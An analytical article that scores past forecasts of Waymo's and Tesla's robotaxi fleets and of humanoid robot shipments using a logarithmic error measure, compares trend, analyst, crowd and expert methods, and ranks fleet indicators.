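The error here is the absolute value of a logarithm:

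```
error = | log10( forecast ÷ outcome ) |
```

The error is the base-10 logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome, ignoring the sign. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. If a fleet turns out to have 1,000 cars, forecasts of 10,000 and 100 give logarithms of 1 and −1, so both errors are 1. As percentages, the errors would be 900% and 90%, which would reward people for guessing low. An error of 0.3 means the forecast was off by a factor of about two, and 0.1 means a factor of about 1.26. The error is undefined when the outcome is zero, as it was for Tesla's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020.

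### Waymo's fleet in early 2022, forecast in May 2018

On 31 May 2018 Waymo had 600 minivans and had announced orders for up to 82,000 more cars. In early 2022 it had about 700 vehicles.

Fiat Chrysler had delivered about 100 minivans and then 500 more in 2017, so the fleet had grown sixfold to about 600. A cautious forecaster could have counted only those vehicles. Others could have used a constant-increase trend, which adds the same number of vehicles each year, or a constant-growth trend, which multiplies the fleet by the same ratio each year.

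```
constant increase    600 + 3.7 years × 500           = 2,450
constant growth      600 × 6^3.7                     ≈ 454,000
all orders           600 + 20,000 + 62,000           = 82,600
dated orders only    600 + two thirds of 20,000      ≈ 13,900
```

The orders with delivery dates are for the Jaguars, which were due between 2020 and 2022. Analysts didn't forecast Waymo's fleet separately, so using their figures requires a guess at its share. IHS Markit forecast that 51,000 self-driving cars would be sold worldwide in 2021, which gives Waymo 5,100 cars at a tenth of sales and 25,500 at half.

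| Method | Forecast | Forecast ÷ 700 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles delivered | 600 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Constant increase | 2,450 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| IHS Markit, with a guessed share | 5,100 to 25,500 | 7 to 36 | 0.86 to 1.56 |
| Dated orders only | 13,900 | 20 | 1.30 |
| All orders | 82,600 | 118 | 2.07 |
| Constant growth | 454,000 | 649 | 2.81 |

The forecast based on delivered vehicles was the most accurate, but only because the fleet barely grew. The worst forecast was also a simple extrapolation, so advice to follow the trend is incomplete.

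Some projections from that period cannot be scored yet. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S* (2017) described a projection that shared self-driving electric cars would cover a quarter of American miles by 2030. Waymo accounted for roughly 0.0065% of passenger miles in spring 2026, so its share would have to double about every five months to reach 25% by the end of 2030.

### Waymo's fleet in April 2026, forecast in May 2025

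In May 2025 Waymo said it had more than 1,500 cars in service and would convert over 2,000 more Jaguars, which it already owned, by the end of 2026. Eleven and a half months later, on 20 April 2026, the fleet stood at 3,791, according to NHTSA's recall record.

The trend forecasts start from the 672 cars in the June 2024 recall. That was about eleven months earlier, so a forecaster could simply repeat the growth since then:

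```
constant increase    1,500 + (1,500 − 672)               = 2,328
constant growth      1,500 × (1,500 ÷ 672)               ≈ 3,350
Waymo's plan         1,500 + 2,000 × (350 ÷ 605 days)    ≈ 2,660
plant output         1,500 + 240 working days × 5        = 2,700
cars in hand         1,500 + 2,000                       = 3,500
```

The figure of five cars a day is an interpretation of "several", the only indication Waymo gave of the Mesa plant's output at the time. The analyst forecast is from Goldman Sachs, which projected that the number of American robotaxis would grow from 1,500 to 35,000 in 2030. At a constant growth rate, that is an increase of about 75% a year, which would put the fleet at roughly 2,560 in April 2026.

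| Method | Forecast | Forecast ÷ 3,791 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in hand, all converted within a year | 3,500 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Constant growth | 3,350 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Plant output | 2,700 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Waymo's plan, spread evenly | 2,660 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,560 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Constant increase | 2,328 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| No change | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every forecast was too low, and the method that had failed worst in 2018 was the second most accurate. The most accurate forecast made the generous assumption that Waymo would convert the cars in 12 months. Waymo had allowed itself 20 months, and a forecaster had no firm reason to expect it to finish that quickly.

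The analyst's score depends on which article the forecaster read. In another article, Goldman Sachs expected a worldwide fleet of "a few million" robotaxis by 2030. If that means three million, the 35,000 American robotaxis would be about 1% of the total, although Waymo alone had about half of the world's robotaxis at the end of 2025.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026, forecast in January 2026

The outcome here is still an estimate, based on Counterpoint Research's count of about 54,000 humanoids for the year, about 42,000 of which went to buyers in China.

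In January Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for China to 28,000, which is the figure to score. A forecaster could also have worked from 2025 shipments, which were about 5,600 in the first half and 10,400 in the second by Counterpoint's count:

```
no change                    16,000
constant increase            15,200 + 20,000     = 35,200
constant growth, half-year   19,300 + 35,900     ≈ 55,200
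constant growth, yearly      16,000 × 13         = 208,000
AgiBot's output              5,000 ÷ 32%         ≈ 15,600
```

The yearly growth ratio comes from Omdia's figures, which imply about 1,000 humanoids in 2024 and 13,000 in 2025. AgiBot announced its 5,000th robot in December and had 32% of the market.

| Method | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth, half-year | 55,200 | 54,000 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
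| Morgan Stanley, China only | 28,000 | 42,000 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Constant increase | 35,200 | 54,000 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| No change | 16,000 | 54,000 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| AgiBot's output | 15,600 | 54,000 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Constant growth, yearly | 208,000 | 54,000 | 3.9 | 0.59 |

The two growth forecasts differ only in whether they use growth over half a year or a full year. The better one uses half-year growth, so someone who had only the annual totals in January couldn't have made it.

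The factory count did badly because the useful data point, AgiBot's 10,000th robot, did not come until 30 March. A forecast made that day from AgiBot's production rate would have had an error of at most 0.06.

### The three tests together

The table below averages the errors. It uses the middle of the IHS Markit range, the full 2018 orders, the cars in hand in 2025 and the half-year growth rate for humanoids. The last column converts the average error back into a factor.

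| Method | Waymo 2022 | Waymo 2026 | Humanoids 2026 | Average error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical count | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Constant increase | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| No change | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| Analysts | 1.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| Constant growth | 2.81 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 9 |
| Company orders or plans | 2.07 | 0.15 | – | 1.11 | 13 |

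Physical counts score best, but only by a small margin. In the 2018 and January 2026 tests, the count gave almost the same number as assuming no change, so only the May 2025 test shows that counting improves on that assumption. Without the 2018 test, assuming constant growth would score far better than any other method, with an average error of 0.03.

A fourth check makes constant growth look less reliable. Waymo had 1,212 driverless cars in November 2024 and 3,067 a year later. Assuming the same growth ratio again would have given a forecast of about 7,760 for November 2026, 1.7 times the actual 4,488 (an error of 0.24). Adding the same number of cars again would have given 4,922, an error of 0.04. Constant growth worked for Waymo in 2025 and failed in 2018 and 2026, and the data available on each date didn't show whether it would work.

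Two of the three tests also concern Waymo, which has the largest fleet, so they may reveal more about one company than about robotaxis. Hindsight affected the choice of indicators too. Instead of counting Waymo's Jaguars in storage, a forecaster in May 2025 could just as easily have relied on Tesla's very large supply of cars and been badly wrong. The uncertainty in the humanoid outcome is larger than most of the forecast errors. For the first half of 2026, the highest published count was about twice the lowest, a gap of 0.32.

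### Forecasts by outsiders

Some forecasters don't sell cars or advise clients. One is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a professor emeritus at MIT, who published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also tracks 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

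Brooks's own record is much better, with one large exception. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that date, but he doesn't count it as a miss because remote staff help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed that rule in mid-2026 for a different prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028, and declared it correct 18 months early. He is probably right about the 50 cities, since Waymo serves 15, but the relaxed rule would also make the San Francisco prediction wrong.

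A "no earlier than" prediction is also easier to get right than a fleet forecast, because it is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Brooks has been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he judged that a Tesla without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment, but the public was riding in Cybercabs in Austin that September. He is just as sceptical of humanoids and expects their hands to remain far less capable than human hands beyond 2036. The boom in humanoid shipments doesn't refute this, because most buyers want the robots for shows and research.

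#### Crowds

*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) reports the results of a 2017–2018 forecasting tournament that put 17 questions about electric and self-driving cars to nearly 1,600 volunteers. One question asked whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018, and under the rules its programme for pre-approved riders counted. The crowd's forecast started at about 75%, fell to 15% early in 2018 and was still there when the question resolved yes in March. The doubters cited legal liability and public mistrust. The minority who were right pointed out that Waymo already had a permit.

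Probability forecasts need a different score, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The crowd's last forecast was 15% and the result was yes, so it scored (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and a perfect forecast 0.

The same tournament included a direct test of factory counts. In July 2017 Tesla aimed to deliver 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3s in the second half of that year. Nearly 90% of the crowd's forecasts were for between 50,000 and 200,000 deliveries by the following July. Forecasters lowered their estimates after Tesla reported building just over 200 Model 3s in the third quarter, against the more than 1,600 Musk had predicted. By early 2018 they were nearly certain, correctly, that deliveries would be below 50,000.

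In April 2018 the organisers asked for a narrower range, and most forecasters relied on a Bloomberg website that estimated production. They settled on 36,000 to 43,000 cars, but Tesla delivered 28,394. Their error was 0.10 to 0.18, much smaller than the 0.55 to 0.85 for forecasts that accepted the company's goal, although the goal-based forecasts looked much further ahead. They mistakenly treated cars built as cars delivered, much as a forecaster might treat vans converted at Mesa as vans in service.

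#### An expert panel and a prediction market

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 330 AI experts and 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* covers a question about the share of American ride-hailing trips that cars with Level 4 automation or higher would provide. The starting point was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, expected it to double:

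```
2027    0.27% × 2 × 2 × 2      ≈ 2.2%
2030    2.2% × 2 × 2 × 2       ≈ 17.3%
```

Mayland thought the experts had given too little weight to physical and regulatory barriers. He said AI capability was like a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because operators have to expand city by city.

Waymo's ride counts support his forecast so far. *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) reports that Waymo provided 4 million rides in 2024, an average of about 77,000 a week. If that was 0.27% of the market, Americans took about 28.5 million ride-hailing trips a week, and Waymo's current half million weekly rides are about 1.8% of that. The 1.8% is an upper limit, because Waymo was already giving more rides than its yearly average by late 2024, which implies a larger market. Even from 1.8%, reaching 7.3% would take four times as many rides as today.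 Waymo would need roughly the 20,000 cars it reportedly wants at the end of 2027, each as busy as its present ones.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Prediction markets have added little. Manifold's *Robotaxi services will win double-digit market share in ride-hailing* let users bet on whether robotaxis would take at least 10% of trips in five major American cities in 2025. The price was 31% at one point and 17% at another. Waymo had an estimated 36 cars in Atlanta, its fifth city, that August, so even 17% was probably too high. The journalist who made the original prediction also decided how the bet settled. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan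 areas will Tesla operate* (2025) was settled using information from Tesla, an awkward choice given how the company reports its fleet.

### Waymo's 20,000 cars

Waymo's own fleet targets are a test with no result yet. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) relays that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The numbers come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, not from a public commitment by Waymo.

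The recalls put the fleet at 4,488 between 6 and 19 November:

```
to reach 8,000 by 31 December 2026     3,512 ÷ 1.4 to 1.8 months  ≈ 2,000 to 2,500 a month
to reach 20,000 by 31 December 2027    15,512 ÷ 13.5 months       ≈ 1,150 a month
recent pace                                                       ≈ 100 a month
```

The first target is out of reach if it means driverless cars, because at the recent pace that fleet will number about 4,650 at the end of 2026. It might be possible if Waymo counts every vehicle it owns, because imports could bring that total to 8,800.

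The second target needs about eleven times the recent pace. Waymo couldn't jump to that pace in January, so a more plausible path has monthly additions rising steadily from 100 to about 2,300 in December 2027. The next table shows what outsiders would see if Waymo followed that path. It assumes that all 3,700 Jaguars keep running and that each new vehicle enters service three months after landing and two months after conversion, which are both shorter delays than the first Ojais had. It also assumes that half of the added cars are parked at the same time and that each depot holds 200, the number Herger saw at one in San Francisco.

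| By the end of | Driverless fleet | New-generation vehicles landed since 2024 | Conversions in that month | New depots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 3 or 4 |
| June 2027 | 9,100 | 10,000 | 1,550 | 11 |
| September 2027 | 13,700 | 16,300 | 2,100 | 23 |
| December 2027 | 20,000 | – | – | 38 |

Import records will be of little use before spring, because the 5,100 vans due by the end of 2026 almost cover the requirement for March. Plant output is an earlier test. In mid-2026 the plant was finishing between 210 and 480 vehicles a month. If output is still below 500 a month in March and the fleet is below 5,500, the target will be practically out of reach.

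About 1,800 vehicles would then have to arrive at port each month from April to September, around five times the 2026 rate. Some may be Hyundais, since Stumpf reported that Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of IONIQ 5 robotaxis for Waymo. Port records will miss any that Hyundai builds in the United States, so a forecaster would also need a count of factory deliveries.

Depots and cities look like the harder limit. Waymo serves 15 US metropolitan areas and is preparing to enter another 12, according to Herger. If it added 300 cars, the top of Boston Consulting Group's range for one operator in one city, to each of the 27 in 2027, its fleet would reach about 12,750. Adding 300 cars in one city in each of the ten foreign countries where Herger lists planned launches would bring the fleet to 15,750, still short of the target.

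The trend forecasts are far lower. Adding 100 cars a month gives about 5,900 at the end of 2027, and repeating the past year's growth of 46% gives about 6,900. A reasonable central forecast is 6,500. The constant-increase trend in the May 2025 test missed by a factor of 1.6 over a year, and the same margin around 6,500 gives a range of roughly 4,000 to 10,600.

### Tesla's miles against Waymo's

JPMorgan expects Tesla's US driverless miles to catch up with Waymo's in 2027, according to *Robotaxi临界点争议升级 特斯拉规模扩张获华尔街看好* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The bank attributes 40% of its valuation of Tesla to robotaxis. In late October, Lambert reported that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla.

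```
Waymo grows 46% a year       7 × 1.57  ≈ 11 times Tesla's October miles
Waymo reaches 20,000 cars    7 × 4.5   ≈ 32 times Tesla's October miles
```

To match Waymo's weekly miles by the end of 2027, Tesla would have to double its own about every four months if Waymo grows at its recent rate, and every three months if Waymo meets its target. Both companies could succeed, but a forecaster who believes one plan has reason to doubt the other.

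The Texas register makes JPMorgan's forecast look less far-fetched than the mileage gap does. If Tesla keeps registering 375 Cybercabs a month, it will have about 6,700 robotaxis in Texas at the end of 2027, close to the trend forecast for Waymo's whole fleet. However, a registered Tesla drives much less than a Waymo. Tesla had about 1,300 cars on the register but drove only a seventh of Waymo's October miles, which is what about 630 Waymos drive. At that rate, 6,700 Teslas would cover the miles of about 3,200 Waymos, half of what Tesla needs, so either registrations or miles per car would have to double.

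Those miles depend mainly on software. 许's *关于Robotaxi规模化部署和Optimus机器人上市节奏，这是摩根大通特斯拉工厂的最新调研* reported that JPMorgan's analysts, after visiting Tesla's Fremont plant, expected the fleet's expansion to speed up from late 2026 or early 2027. They tied this to version 15 of Tesla's driving software, due before the end of 2026. Tesla told them it was deliberately limiting how many Model Ys it moved into the fleet. The software's release date, and whether weekly miles jump in the following months, will therefore test the forecast sooner than any factory count.

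### Ranking the indicators

This order applies to forecasts of a robotaxi fleet up to about a year ahead.

| Rank | Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dated counts of cars that can drive alone | Adding the previous year's increase gave an error of 0.04 for November 2026 |
| 2 | A paid driverless service with permits | Waymo and Pony.ai had one when they met their 2025 plans; Tesla had none and missed |
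| 3 | Base vehicles in hand | Error of 0.03 for Waymo in 2026, but no help with Tesla |
| 4 | Converted vehicles on a lot | 684 in August 2026, against about 310 additions in the next three months (0.34) |
| 5 | Entries on a state register | Tesla had about twice as many Cybercabs registered as riders had logged (0.33) |
| 6 | Sensors and other parts | Lidar shipments for robotics more than tripled while Waymo's fleet grew by 46% |
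| 7 | Nameplate capacity and "up to" orders | Error of 2.07 for Waymo's 2018 orders |

The top three indicators work best together. The fleet count gives the starting point and pace, the permits show whether that pace can continue, and the number of base vehicles limits how large the fleet can get. The permit indicator is based on very few cases, but it ranks above base vehicles because Tesla had almost unlimited cars in 2025 and still missed its targets.

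Converted vehicles are closer to service than base vehicles, but they rank lower because a step after conversion was the constraint at Mesa. They would move up the list if conversion became the constraint, which would probably happen by mid-2027 on the steeper path to 20,000 cars.

For humanoids, the evidence supports only a rough ranking. Finished-robot milestones from large makers rank first, based on AgiBot's March announcement. Research firms' shipment totals rank second because they cover the whole industry but disagree with one another. Joint-module shipments rank third because they still mostly reflect one customer. Announced capacity ranks last, as it does for robotaxis.
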